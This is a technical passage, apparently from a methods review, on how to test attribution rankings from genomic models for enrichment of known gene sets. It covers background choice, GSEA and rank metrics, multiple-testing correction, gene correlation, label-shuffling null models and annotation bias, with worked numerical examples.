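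If the model took all 12,000 genes as inputs, the second and third rows are both valid. The second compares the list with a random draw from the inputs, while the third tests whether the ranking favours markers among genes that vary enough to be useful. The third is closer to what a researcher wants to know about an explanation. If the model was trained on only the 2,000 variable genes, as many are, a background of 12,000 would be as wrong as one of 20,000.

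In *CLinNET*, Bakhshayeshi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict neurocognitive disorders from deleted and duplicated stretches of DNA. They gave it the 14,511 protein-coding genes, out of 18,230, that are active in nervous-system tissue. They then tested the top tenth by SHAP value, 1,452 genes, for enrichment against all protein-coding genes. The most enriched sets included one for synapses that use the signalling chemical glutamate.

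Suppose every gene in a set is active in the nervous system. A random tenth of the model's inputs would contain 10% of that set, but the expected share used in the test is only 8%, because it is calculated by dividing 1,452 by 18,230. The set would look about 1.26 times enriched even if the SHAP values were random. An error of this size is unlikely to explain the strongest results, which had p-values below 10⁻¹², but it could make borderline sets pass the significance threshold.

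The error can be much larger in RNA sequencing. Current human annotation lists about 78,000 genes, of which an experiment typically detects 12,000 to 20,000 in any one tissue. Bora and colleagues compared untreated leukaemia cells with ones given the drug azacitidine and found 207 enriched pathways when they used the detected genes as the background. When they used all annotated genes instead, they found the same 207 plus 601 false ones, which made up three-quarters of the total.

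They also ran 100 simulations with the two backgrounds. With the wrong one, some gene sets, including some related to cancer, came out as false positives every time. A researcher explaining a cancer classifier could easily take such a result as confirmation.

Bora and colleagues suggest counting genes as detected if they pass a threshold, such as an average of 10 reads per sample. For a trained model, the background is the model's list of input genes, but the researcher still has to supply that list to the enrichment software. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, compared 15 popular tools and found that all of them make this step optional, sometimes placing it under "advanced options".

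### Tests that use the whole ranking

With a cut-off at rank 100, the hypergeometric test treats the genes at ranks 1 and 100 alike, as it does those at ranks 101 and 12,000. Rank-based tests avoid the cut-off by using every gene's position. The best known is gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) developed for differential expression.

GSEA goes down the ranking from the top and keeps a running sum, which rises at each gene in the reference set S and falls at every other gene. After k genes the sum is

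$$\frac{\sum_{t\le k,\; g_t\in S}|r_t|^{w}}{\sum_{g_t\in S}|r_t|^{w}}\;-\;\frac{\text{number of genes outside } S \text{ among the first } k}{N-K}$$

where g_t is the gene at rank t, r_t is its score and w sets how much the size of the score matters. The enrichment score is the value furthest from zero, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the set clusters near the top and negative if it clusters near the bottom.

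With w = 0, every gene in the set raises the sum by the same amount. Subramanian and colleagues found that their earlier version of GSEA, which used equal steps, gave high scores to sets clustered in the middle of the ranking. One set of immune genes had p = 0.023 in a comparison of male and female cells, although its genes had little to do with sex. When the steps were weighted by score, its p-value rose to 0.54.

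Weighting can make the result misleading if a few genes have very large attribution scores. A marker at rank 1 that accounts for half of its set's total score raises the running sum to 0.5 on its own, wherever the other markers rank. GSEA software can list the "leading edge", the genes in the set that come at or before the running sum's peak. If the leading edge is a single gene, the model may depend on that gene and not on the pathway.

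A simpler measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen marker ranks above a randomly chosen other gene. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1. The corresponding significance test is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test.

Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Precision at a given rank is the share of genes down to that rank that are markers, and average precision is the mean of this share over the positions of all the markers:

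$$AP=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

where r_i is the rank of the i-th marker from the top. With three markers at ranks 1, 4 and 10, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10)/3 = 0.6. Recall among the top k is simpler still, as it is the share of all markers that appear in the first k places.

The running example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the six listed markers are spread evenly through the top 100 places and the other 114 are spread evenly through the remaining 11,900.

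| Measure | This ranking | Average for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the top 100 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Average precision | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The hypergeometric test gives p = 0.0005, but the rank-sum test gives about 0.2, because 95% of the markers are scattered at random. The unweighted running sum peaks at only 0.04, while a random ranking typically reaches about 0.08 in one direction or the other. If each listed marker scores ten times as much as each of the other markers, the weighted sum peaks at 0.34. All these results correctly describe the same ranking, in which only the top contains more markers than chance predicts.

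### Choosing a test for attribution scores

Rank-based tests generally do better than over-representation analysis on differential expression. Ziemann and colleagues analysed data from 37 lung cancer patients, then repeated the analysis on smaller samples. With five patients, a fast version of GSEA, a rank-based test, recovered a median of 73% of the pathways it had found in the full dataset, while over-representation analysis recovered 42%. However, Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 comparative studies in *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* and found no method that performed consistently well in every setting, with mixed results for both GSEA and over-representation analysis.

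A sparse model may use only a few genes, like the XGBoost classifier that needed 22, and give all the others an attribution score of zero. In a rank-based test, these thousands of tied genes should share an average rank, because otherwise the software may order them by their position in the data file. A hypergeometric test on the genes with non-zero scores makes more sense for such a model. A rank-based test suits a model that relies on many genes, provided their order is reasonably stable when the model is retrained.

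If the researcher keeps the sign of the scores, a gene set with both strongly positive and strongly negative scores may look unremarkable because they cancel in an average. Maleki and colleagues describe this weakness in tests that compare a set's average score or rank with that of the other genes. Absolute scores avoid this problem, but they place the genes with the least attributed importance at the bottom of the ranking, so a large negative enrichment score no longer indicates genes that count against the class.

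For a cut-off test, the researcher can list genes with positive and negative scores separately. Bora and colleagues found that combining genes with raised and lowered expression in one list gave 82% fewer significant pathways than testing them separately, because genes in the same pathway usually change in the same direction. Separating genes by the sign of their attribution scores may not have the same benefit. A gene can push the output towards cancer when its expression is unusually high or unusually low, so the sign of its score doesn't show which way its expression changed.

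Some studies build the direction of a gene's effect into the ranking. *Regulators of homologous recombination deficiency identified by machine learning* ranks genes by the correlation between their SHAP values and their measured values, multiplied by a term that grows with their overall importance. This puts genes whose higher values raise the model's output at one end of the ranking and genes whose higher values lower it at the other. The ranking suits GSEA better than raw signed scores do, but it covers only the genes the study had already selected for the model.

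Filtering matters because GSEA compares a set with the rest of the ranking. Tripathi, Glazko and Emmert-Streib found in *Ensuring the statistical soundness of competitive gene set approaches* that filtering the data beforehand severely distorts GSEA and two related methods. *CPTCs Drive Somatic-Visceral Communication via the Wnt Axis in Somatic Mechanotherapy* applies GSEA to the top 100 SHAP genes, after requiring a positive score and significant differential expression. The paper describes this as more conservative than running GSEA on differential expression alone. But the test can then only show which sets rank higher within those 100 genes. Testing whether a set is over-represented among them would require the genes that the filter removed.

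An incomplete reference set affects some measures more than others. Suppose a perfect ranking puts 240 true markers first, but biologists have discovered only a random half of them. Average precision falls from 1 to about 0.5, because every undiscovered marker counts as an error. The area under the ROC curve is still 0.995, and recall of the known markers in the top 240 is still 100%. Recall is safer than average precision when many true markers are missing from the reference set, as long as the known ones are a fair sample.

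Recall is also easy to plot. *Modelling transcription with explainable AI uncovers context-specific epigenetic gene regulation* ranks genes by the summed SHAP importance of three proteins that act on chromatin, the packaged form of DNA, and plots the share of the proteins' direct targets found at each point down the ranking. The targets come from experiments that rapidly removed the proteins from cells, so the reference set is based on an intervention. The same graph shows a ranking by the amount of protein measured at each gene, which is a more demanding baseline than chance.

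### Testing thousands of gene sets

A researcher who tests a single reference set, chosen in advance, can use its p-value without correction. Most studies instead test every set in a database. One version of MSigDB, a widely used collection, has 32,284 gene sets, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 1,600 significant sets by chance. Bora and colleagues drew 1,000 genes at random and tested them against Reactome, a pathway database. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 10.4 pathways were significant at 0.01 before correction for multiple testing. After correction, the average was 0.02 pathways.

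The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests to limit the chance of reporting even one false positive. In the running example, p = 0.000489 becomes 0.049 if the marker set is one of 100 tested and 0.98 if it is one of 2,000.

Most genomics studies use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported sets that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

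$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where i is the position in that order, m is the number of sets tested and q is the accepted false discovery rate. Every set up to that position counts as significant. With 2,000 sets and q = 0.05, a p-value of 0.000489 passes if at least 20 sets have p-values that small. Chance alone would produce about one, so roughly one in 20 of those results would be false.

Several significant gene sets can reflect a single finding. Subramanian and colleagues compared cancer cell lines with and without mutations in p53, a gene that helps prevent tumours. Three signalling pathways were at or near the significance threshold in the mutant cells. Their leading edges contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, with four genes common to all three. Those genes belong to another pathway, which the researchers identified as a key difference between the two groups.

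### Choosing what to report

Correcting for the number of gene sets doesn't account for choices the authors make afterwards. If 200 sets pass at a false discovery rate of 5%, about 10 of them are probably false. The authors may then discuss the five that best fit the disease, but the 5% rate applies to all 200 sets, not to those five. The five may well be more credible, but the extra credibility comes from what the authors already knew about the disease.

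A large database also makes it easy to find a relevant match by chance. A cancer researcher might accept sets for cell division, DNA repair, cell death, inflammation or any of dozens of signalling pathways. If 200 of 2,000 sets would count as relevant, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 gives about 10 relevant matches by chance.

The same applies to the cut-off, the enrichment method and the database. In *To Tweak or Not to Tweak*, Wünsch, Sauer and colleagues (2025) imitated a researcher who tries many variants of an analysis and keeps whichever gives the preferred result. They did this for three different goals, using two standard gene expression datasets. The scope for exaggerated results was particularly large for a group of methods that researchers often use despite frequent criticism.

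*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) proposes a way to correct for having tried several variants of an analysis. The researcher shuffles the data many times, runs every variant on each shuffled copy, and counts how often the smallest p-value is at least as low as the smallest from the real data. This works well for cut-offs because the tests overlap (the top 100 genes are all in the top 200), which makes a Bonferroni correction too strict. A simpler solution is to show the result at every cut-off, as Hanczar and colleagues did.

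### Small p-values and large effects

A p-value depends on both the size of an enrichment and the amount of data. In the running example, the top 100 genes contain six times as many markers as chance predicts, with p = 0.0005. If the researcher instead takes the top 3,000 genes and finds 47 markers where chance predicts 30, the p-value is about 0.0004, slightly smaller than before, but the enrichment is only 1.6-fold.

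The sixfold figure is uncertain because it rests on six genes. A 95% confidence interval for a count of six runs from about 2.2 to 13, and the expected number is 1, so the true enrichment could plausibly be from twofold to thirteenfold. Some programs report an odds ratio instead, which is 6.6 here. Ziemann and colleagues advise caution with results that depend on an overlap of three or fewer genes.

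Bakhshayeshi and colleagues report a p-value of 1.27 × 10⁻¹¹ for the overlap between their top tenth of genes and known neurocognitive disorder genes. The overlap was 78 genes, twice the average of 39 for 1,000 random lists. This difference is real but much less striking than the p-value. Counting results from 1,000 random lists can't give a p-value below about one in 1,000, so the reported value must depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as a normal curve.

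As a control, they also checked the same list for genes linked to cardiovascular disease. It contained 23, exactly the average expected by chance. This makes it less likely that the ranking favours disease genes of any kind, which a smaller p-value in the main test could not have shown.

Sorting results by p-value also favours large, general gene sets. A set of 1,000 genes can reach significance with a slight enrichment, while a set of 15 needs a strong one. Bora and colleagues recommend removing the sets that fail the false discovery threshold and then sorting the rest by the size of the enrichment.

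### How often studies get this wrong

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined a random sample of open-access articles published in 2019. The sample included 186 articles with 235 enrichment analyses. The articles described an appropriate background for only 8 of the 197 over-representation analyses. For the rest, the background was unsuitable or not stated. The researchers also found no correction for multiple testing in 43% of analyses and no statistical test in 14. Only 15% of the 235 were free of major problems.

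A paper that doesn't describe its background may still have used the right one, so these figures don't show that 95% of the results were wrong. The survey covered enrichment analyses in general, most of them unrelated to attribution. The researchers later extended it to 1,630 analyses and found almost no relation between the quality of the analysis and the rank of the journal.

To measure the effect of these errors, Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven RNA-sequencing datasets. They defined the similarity of two analyses as the number of pathways found by both divided by the number found by either. Analyses that used all annotated genes as the background had an average similarity of only 44% to the correct analysis. In an experiment on liver cells exposed to high glucose, 39% of the over-representation results and 25% of the rank-based test results appeared significant only because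 of the missing correction.

Software can also introduce errors, some of which make enrichment look weaker. Ziemann and colleagues found that several tools, including the popular clusterProfiler and g:Profiler, remove genes from the background if they don't belong to any gene set in the database. Suppose a database covers only 6,000 of the 12,000 genes in the running example, but includes all the markers and 80 of the 100 listed genes. The expected overlap rises from 1 to 1.6, and the apparent enrichment falls from 6-fold to 3.75-fold. When Ziemann and colleagues corrected this in seven datasets, the number of significant sets typically rose by 31% to 94%. One argument for removing these genes is that a gene with no annotation could never have counted as a match, but a tool that removes them without telling the user changes the background they chose.

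A second error makes results look stronger. Some tools drop every gene set that shares no gene with the list and correct only for the sets that remain. If 1,500 of 2,000 sets are dropped, a set with a p-value of 0.000489 passes the Benjamini–Hochberg test when 5 sets, including itself, have p-values that small, instead of 20. The problem is worse for lists of fewer than 500 genes, which include most top-ranked lists from attribution studies. Of the web tools that Ziemann and colleagues checked, ShinyGO, PANTHER and STRING had neither error.

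### Gene length and detection

Choosing the right background and correction can't remove a bias in the measurements. In RNA sequencing, long genes produce more fragments than short ones with the same activity, so they are easier to detect and more likely to show a significant difference. Standard processing can correct for length if the effect is the same in every sample, but *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* (Mandelboum, Manber et al., 2019) showed that the effect often varies between samples.

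They examined 35 human and mouse datasets and, in 30 of them, found strong statistical evidence that a gene's apparent change in expression was related to its length. The relationship was usually modest, with a median correlation of 0.18. It also appeared between replicates (repeated samples from the same experimental condition), so it must have come from the measurement process. When they ran GSEA on pairs of replicates, they regularly found hundreds of enriched gene sets, even after correcting for multiple testing.

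Many of these false results involved sets whose genes are unusually long or short. The genes for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, are short, while those for the material between cells are long. In cells treated with the inflammatory protein TNF, GSEA detected the expected inflammatory response but also falsely reported enrichment of short mitochondrial genes. Adjusting for gene length separately in each sample removed the mitochondrial result and kept the inflammatory one.

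If a laboratory processed one class of samples differently from the other, a classifier could learn the resulting bias and rely on long or short genes, which the enrichment test would then match to real biological categories. Comparing gene lengths inside and outside the top-ranked list is a quick check for this. Adjusting the expression data before training is better than correcting the list afterwards. Mandelboum and colleagues also reduced false results by switching to tests that account for correlations between genes, although these tests detected fewer real effects.

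## Correlated genes and the choice of null model

In the running example, the hypergeometric test gave p = 0.0005 for six markers among the top 100 of 12,000 genes. The test treats the markers as separate pieces of evidence, but the expression of genes in the same pathway is often correlated. When one of these genes ranks highly, the others may too, so the six matches may provide only as much evidence as one.

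Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 120 markers form 20 groups of six, and that the genes in a group always rank next to each other. In a random ranking, each group has about a 1 in 120 chance of being in the top 100, so the average overlap is still one marker. But the overlap is usually zero and occasionally six or more. The probability of at least six is 1 − (119/120)²⁰, or about 15%, which is roughly 300 times the hypergeometric p-value.

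### How much correlation it takes

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, measured the effect in less extreme data. They simulated 10,000 genes in two groups of ten people, with no real difference between the groups. The genes formed 100 sets of 100, with a fixed correlation between genes in the same set and none between sets. For each simulated dataset, they listed the genes that appeared to differ between the groups at p < 0.05 and ran the hypergeometric test on every set.

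| Correlation within sets | Sets with p < 0.05 | Sets with p < 0.001 | Sets with p < 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.13% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

A valid test would give at most 5%, 0.1% and 0.0001% in the three columns. The hypergeometric test starts to fail at correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, and it fails worst for very small p-values. Only very small p-values survive a correction for thousands of gene sets, so the correction does little to prevent false positives.

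Tests that compare a set's average score with the average of the other genes are more sensitive to correlation. If m genes have scores with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ̄, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\bar\rho\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the variance inflation factor. With independent genes it equals 1. With m = 100 genes and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 100 genes carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. The true standard error is then 2.4 times the assumed one. A result that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for p = 0.05, is really 0.8 standard errors away, and chance alone produces a result at least that large about 42% of the time.

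Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated correlated genes and found that four existing tests gave false positives 37% to 42% of the time at a 5% threshold. A count of genes above a cut-off is less sensitive because it records only whether each gene passed. If the ranking uses absolute scores, the count also ignores the direction of each gene's effect.

Correlations of this size are common in real gene sets. Wu and Smyth examined more than 3,200 sets in each of three datasets, after removing the differences between experimental groups. In breast tumours, 96% of the sets had a positive average correlation. Even in sorted blood stem cells from inbred mice, nearly half the sets had an inflation factor significantly above 1.

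Yaari, Bolen and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, showed that ignoring correlation between genes can produce plausible false positives. They took blood samples from hepatitis C patients who had all responded poorly to interferon treatment, and split the samples at random into two groups 10,000 times. A test that ignored correlation found a difference in the genes that interferon activates in 68.5% of the splits, where 5% would be expected, and a hepatitis researcher would probably have accepted that difference as real.

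Correlation between genes can remove almost all the apparent evidence in a large gene set. Taguchi and Turki (2026), in *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, studied RNA from orphan genes, which have no recognisable counterpart in other species. Their psoriasis data contained 1,538 usable orphan transcripts with an estimated correlation of 0.185. This gave an inflation factor of 285, making the set equivalent to 5.4 independent transcripts. They warn that 285 may be an overestimate because the data came from only 24 patients. In two cancers, sets of 611 and 649 transcripts were equivalent to about 46 and 14 independent ones, respectively.

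### Correcting for correlation

Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA, estimates the correlation between genes within each set and increases the standard error accordingly. In their simulation, its false positive rate was 4.7% to 4.8%. When Mandelboum and colleagues used it to counter gene-length bias, it removed the false result in all seven datasets but missed the true result in two.

Researchers can also set the correlation themselves. RDocumentation's *limma*, a manual for the software that contains CAMERA, suggests 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and interpretable results. For a set of 100 genes, this gives an inflation factor of 1.99, a third of the factor at 0.05. The choice can determine whether a set is significant, so running the test at both values, as *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* describes, is a sensible precaution.

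*Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* explains that CAMERA's correction assumes the genes' scores are about as correlated as their expression. This is reasonable for differential expression, because two genes whose expression rises and falls together will also show similar differences between groups. It may not hold for attributions. A trained model may rely on one of two genes with almost identical expression and ignore the other, so their attributions differ and the correction is too strict. A graph network that pools information from neighbouring genes could instead make attributions more correlated than expression, and the correction would then be too lenient. The correction should use the correlation between scores across repeats of the whole study, each with new samples and a newly trained model, but a researcher can't estimate this from a single model.

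### Two null hypotheses and two kinds of resampling

Goeman and Bühlmann describe two choices that researchers often leave to their software. One is the null hypothesis. Under a competitive null hypothesis, which the hypergeometric test uses, the genes in a set differ between the groups no more often than other genes do. Under a self-contained null hypothesis, none of the genes in the set differs.

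Self-contained tests generally have more power, according to the studies that Mubeen and colleagues reviewed, but their null hypothesis can be too easy to reject. A single differing gene may be enough to reject it, according to *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms*. In the breast cancer data of Bontonou and colleagues, where about 90% of genes differed, almost any gene set would have been significant under such a test.

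The other choice is whether to resample genes or people. Resampling genes means drawing random gene sets while keeping the same people, so the p-value describes what would happen with new genes measured in those people. Resampling people, usually by shuffling their disease labels, leaves the gene set unchanged and preserves the correlations between genes. The p-value then describes what would happen with new people, which is what a biologist means by repeating the experiment.

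Goeman and Bühlmann strongly recommend resampling people and testing a self-contained hypothesis. They give the example of a gene-resampling method whose developers said it could produce statistically meaningful results from a single pair of samples. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that a p-value from one pair gives no information about the next pair.

Wu and Smyth object that shuffling labels changes the hypothesis. In shuffled data no gene is truly related to the label, whereas the competitive hypothesis allows many genes to be, as long as the set is no different from the rest. Goeman and Bühlmann acknowledge the same problem in tests that combine a competitive score with shuffled labels, as GSEA does. GSEA can also shuffle genes, and *Gene set analysis methods* (Mathur, Rotroff and colleagues, 2018) describes the two settings as tests of different hypotheses.

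With attribution scores, the two kinds of resampling answer these questions:

| What the researcher resamples | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | The trained model and its scores | Do the markers rank higher in this model than randomly chosen input genes? |
| Labels, with retraining | The expression data and the training procedure | Do the markers rank higher than they would if the labels had nothing to do with expression? |

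The literal self-contained null hypothesis is that no marker contributes to the output. It is useless for most neural networks because nearly every input gets a nonzero score. The scores should instead be compared with those from models trained on data with no real signal. Enrichment software can't make this comparison from a finished ranking alone, because a ranking contains no samples to shuffle.

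### Random gene sets and breast cancer survival

Research on cancer survival provides the best-known demonstration that "no association" can be the wrong baseline. Many studies had derived a gene signature (a list of genes whose expression reflects some biological process) from cells or animals, shown that it predicted survival in breast cancer patients, and concluded that the process matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested that argument in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*.

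They began with three signatures unrelated to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice, and the location of skin cells on the body. They summarised each signature's genes in a single score, split 295 patients at the median score and compared survival in the two halves. All three were significantly associated with survival.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight signatures (60%) did not predict outcome significantly better than the random sets, and 11 (23%) did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome.

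The shared cause was proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide. Venet and colleagues measured it with the 1% of genes whose expression most closely followed PCNA, a standard proliferation marker, in normal tissues. More than half of all genes in the breast tumours were correlated with this measure. Adjusting the data for it removed almost all the association with outcome, for published and random signatures alike. As a control, they shuffled the proliferation values among patients before adjusting, and the associations remained. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature wasn't enough to remove the effect of proliferation, because many other genes were also correlated with it.

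Venet and colleagues studied how gene sets are associated with survival. They didn't explain a trained model or compute attributions, so their percentages don't apply to enrichment tests on attribution scores, but those tests also need a realistic baseline. If a model predicts survival and its top-ranked genes match a stem-cell signature, the match may occur only because both track proliferation. It would be a poor reason to conclude that the model uses stem-cell biology in particular.

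Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) replied to Venet and colleagues while defending their own 17-gene signature in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*. They argued that Venet and colleagues had counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological signature predicts that high values mean a worse outcome. Requiring the right direction would halve the number of chance matches, and requiring it separately for raised and lowered genes would halve it again. They also argued that a real signature should work in several independent groups of patients. When they tested the mouse-defeat signature on other patients, it had little or no association with outcome, with hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1 (1 means no difference in risk).

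The retest is weaker than it looks because it included only patients with HER2-positive tumours. Venet and colleagues had noted that proliferation predicts outcome mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, so a signature that works through proliferation might well fail in many of these patients. Replication also can't remove a shared cause that is present in every cohort. When Venet and colleagues had repeated their comparison of the 47 signatures in a second cohort, only about 30% beat the best 5% of random sets.

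Still, both points are useful for attribution studies, where a researcher can state in advance which genes should push the output towards the disease and can repeat the enrichment test on independent data. Liu and colleagues also accepted the main remedy and compared their own signature with 1,000 random ones. It ranked second, twelfth and second in three groups of patients.

### Random phenotypes instead of random genes

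Random gene sets were the right control for Venet and colleagues because so many genes predicted survival. They are a poor control when the genes in the reference set are much more correlated with each other than those in a random set. Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, found this problem in studies that use brain atlases, which record the expression of thousands of genes in many brain regions. Researchers correlate each gene's map with another map, such as one of the density of a cell type, and test whether the high-scoring genes are enriched for a biological process. Attribution studies also score each gene and then test for enrichment.

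Fulcher and colleagues replaced the map of interest with 10,000 maps of random numbers and ran the standard enrichment test on each. After correction for multiple testing, the average Gene Ontology category was significant for 1.5% of the random maps in mice and 1.0% in humans. When they also scrambled each gene's expression to destroy the correlations, the average was 0.002%. The rate with the real expression data was 875 times as high in mice and 582 times as high in humans.

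The multiples are large partly because the starting rate was very low. The differences between categories are more worrying. "Regulation of synaptic plasticity" was significant for 23% of the random maps in mice, and "learning" for 20%. Genes involved in brain function have strongly correlated expression across the brain, so the false positives tended to be categories that a neuroscientist would find convincing. Fulcher and colleagues also surveyed published analyses and found that researchers reported categories with high false-positive rates more often.

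They solved this by comparing each category's score with the scores that the same category gets from random maps, which keeps the genes and their correlations intact. They tested the method on 14 maps of brain connections and cell densities. Nine maps had at least one significant category when the null model used random genes, only one did when it used random maps, and none did when the random maps also had similar values in neighbouring regions, as real maps do.

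Only one map, the density of inhibitory cells in mice, kept its significant categories, and their number rose from 8 when the null model used random genes to 149 when it used random maps. This density follows a broad pattern shared by many genes, so almost any gene set correlates with it better than with a random map. Proliferation could have the same effect in tumours. If a disease label follows a pattern that runs through much of the genome, a random phenotype is too weak a null model, and the comparison with random genes is stricter.

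### Shuffling the labels and retraining

For a trained model, the equivalent of a random phenotype is a shuffled set of labels. Goeman and Bühlmann set out the procedure for differential expression, and it extends to attributions as follows:

1. Fix the model type, training settings, attribution method, cut-off and reference set, and count the markers k in the real top-ranked list.
2. Shuffle the labels among the samples and train a new model from scratch.
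3. Compute the attributions for the new model, rank the genes in the same way and count the markers again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps B times.

If k_b is the count from shuffle b, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with } k_b\ge k}{B+1}$$

In the running example, suppose 30 of 999 shuffled models place at least six markers in their top 100. The p-value is then 0.031 instead of 0.0005. The shuffled models have the same correlated genes as inputs as the real model, so blocks of markers enter their lists together too. They also share any bias of the architecture or attribution method toward highly variable genes, which would count as a discovery in a comparison with random genes.

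The shuffling has to follow the study design. If samples come from several hospitals, the researcher should shuffle labels within each hospital, because otherwise a model that distinguishes hospitals will appear to have learned the disease. Shuffling within each source is impossible when label and source coincide, as they nearly do with TCGA tumours and GTEx normal tissue. Paired samples from the same patient have to stay paired. The procedure also works poorly in small studies. Yaari and colleagues put the minimum at roughly seven samples per group, and with four in each group there are only 70 ways to assign the labels.

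Retraining for 999 shuffles on one machine takes about a week if the model takes ten minutes to train and explain, and more than a year if it takes ten hours. If the real ranking is an average over 25 models, each shuffle needs 25 models too. The runs are independent, so a researcher with many machines can do them in parallel, and can reuse the same shuffled models for every gene set and cut-off.

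Testing a whole database takes far more shuffles than testing one gene set. With 2,000 gene sets, a Bonferroni correction requires p-values of 0.000025 or less, which takes at least 39,999 shuffles. Fulcher and colleagues avoided a similar problem by fitting a normal curve to 40,000 random results per category, but they recommend full resampling for a specific analysis. Testing a few reference sets chosen in advance is more practical. For a single set, 99 shuffles are enough to reach p = 0.01, and there is little reason to continue if several of the first 20 already match the real count.

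A small p-value from this procedure shows that the overlap depends on a real relation between expression and the labels, but not that the markers matter more than other genes related to the label. For example, de Leeuw, Mooij and colleagues (2015) tested *MAGMA*, their gene-set method, on simulated traits influenced by many variants scattered at random across the genome, so that no gene set was special. Their self-contained test gave far too many positive results, while their competitive test did not. Counting markers in a top-ranked list is less vulnerable to this problem because a marker can enter the list only by displacing another gene, but Goeman and Bühlmann note that the error rate for the competitive hypothesis is still unknown when the labels are shuffled. Reporting the comparison with random input genes alongside the one with shuffled labels addresses both points.

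The label-shuffling procedure also does not test whether the attributions are faithful to the model. Suppose an attribution method did not use the model at all and scored each gene by its differential expression between the classes. Its list could be full of known cancer genes with the real labels, and the enrichment would disappear with shuffled labels. The method would then pass the test without revealing anything about the model. It would do especially well if biologists had compiled the reference set from differential expression.

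## Bias and circularity in the list of known biology

The null models described so far all take the reference set as given. But a reference set records what people have studied. Curators compile most databases from published findings about individual genes. A gene that nobody has investigated has no entry, so an enrichment test treats it as irrelevant to the disease.

### How research attention shapes a reference set

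The Gene Ontology links the gene for transforming growth factor beta 1, a signalling protein, to more than 1,000 terms, but a gene called chromosome 6 open reading frame 62 to only two, according to *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*. Another 611 protein-coding genes have no terms.

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 when a few genes have nearly all of them. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew almost sixfold. Some of the rise may come from wider coverage, because the calculation leaves out genes with no annotations and thousands of genes received their first few in those years. But when Haynes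 and colleagues simulated several patterns of growth, the closest match was one in which new annotations went increasingly to genes that already had many.

Some genes have more annotations than others, and one proposed explanation is a self-perpetuating cycle. An experiment yields hundreds of interesting genes, and the researchers run an enrichment test on them. The results draw their attention to genes with known functions, which they then study further, and those genes gain more annotations. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found the same preference for well-studied genes in how researchers write up their results. Across 148 studies of gene expression, 18,295 genes differed significantly in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, which were much better studied than the rest.

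Research attention partly follows biological importance. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that the most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to have genetic evidence of importance, but received about 13 times as much attention. Attention also reflects history. Genes reported by 1991, 16% of the total, accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues could also predict the number of papers about a gene from 15 basic properties, including its length and the amount of RNA it produces in several tissues, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the predicted and actual numbers.

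Some of these properties can also raise a gene's attribution score. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that the 500 most-studied genes had a median expression level of 21.1, compared with 5.5 for a sample of little-studied genes. Attribution with a baseline of zero favours highly expressed genes, so it will tend to favour well-studied ones too.

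Suppose a quarter of the 12,000 genes in the running example are well studied, and 90 of the 120 markers are among them. Suppose also that an attribution method favours highly expressed genes, and that 75 of its top 100 are therefore well studied, regardless of the disease. The top 100 will contain 2.3 markers on average instead of 1, and the probability of finding six or more will be about 0.03 instead of 0.0005. Drawing the random genes from those with a similar number of publications to those in the top 100 would correct for this. The bias can be strong in disease-gene lists, and almost no gene had fewer than 15 publications in the curated lists that *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* examined.

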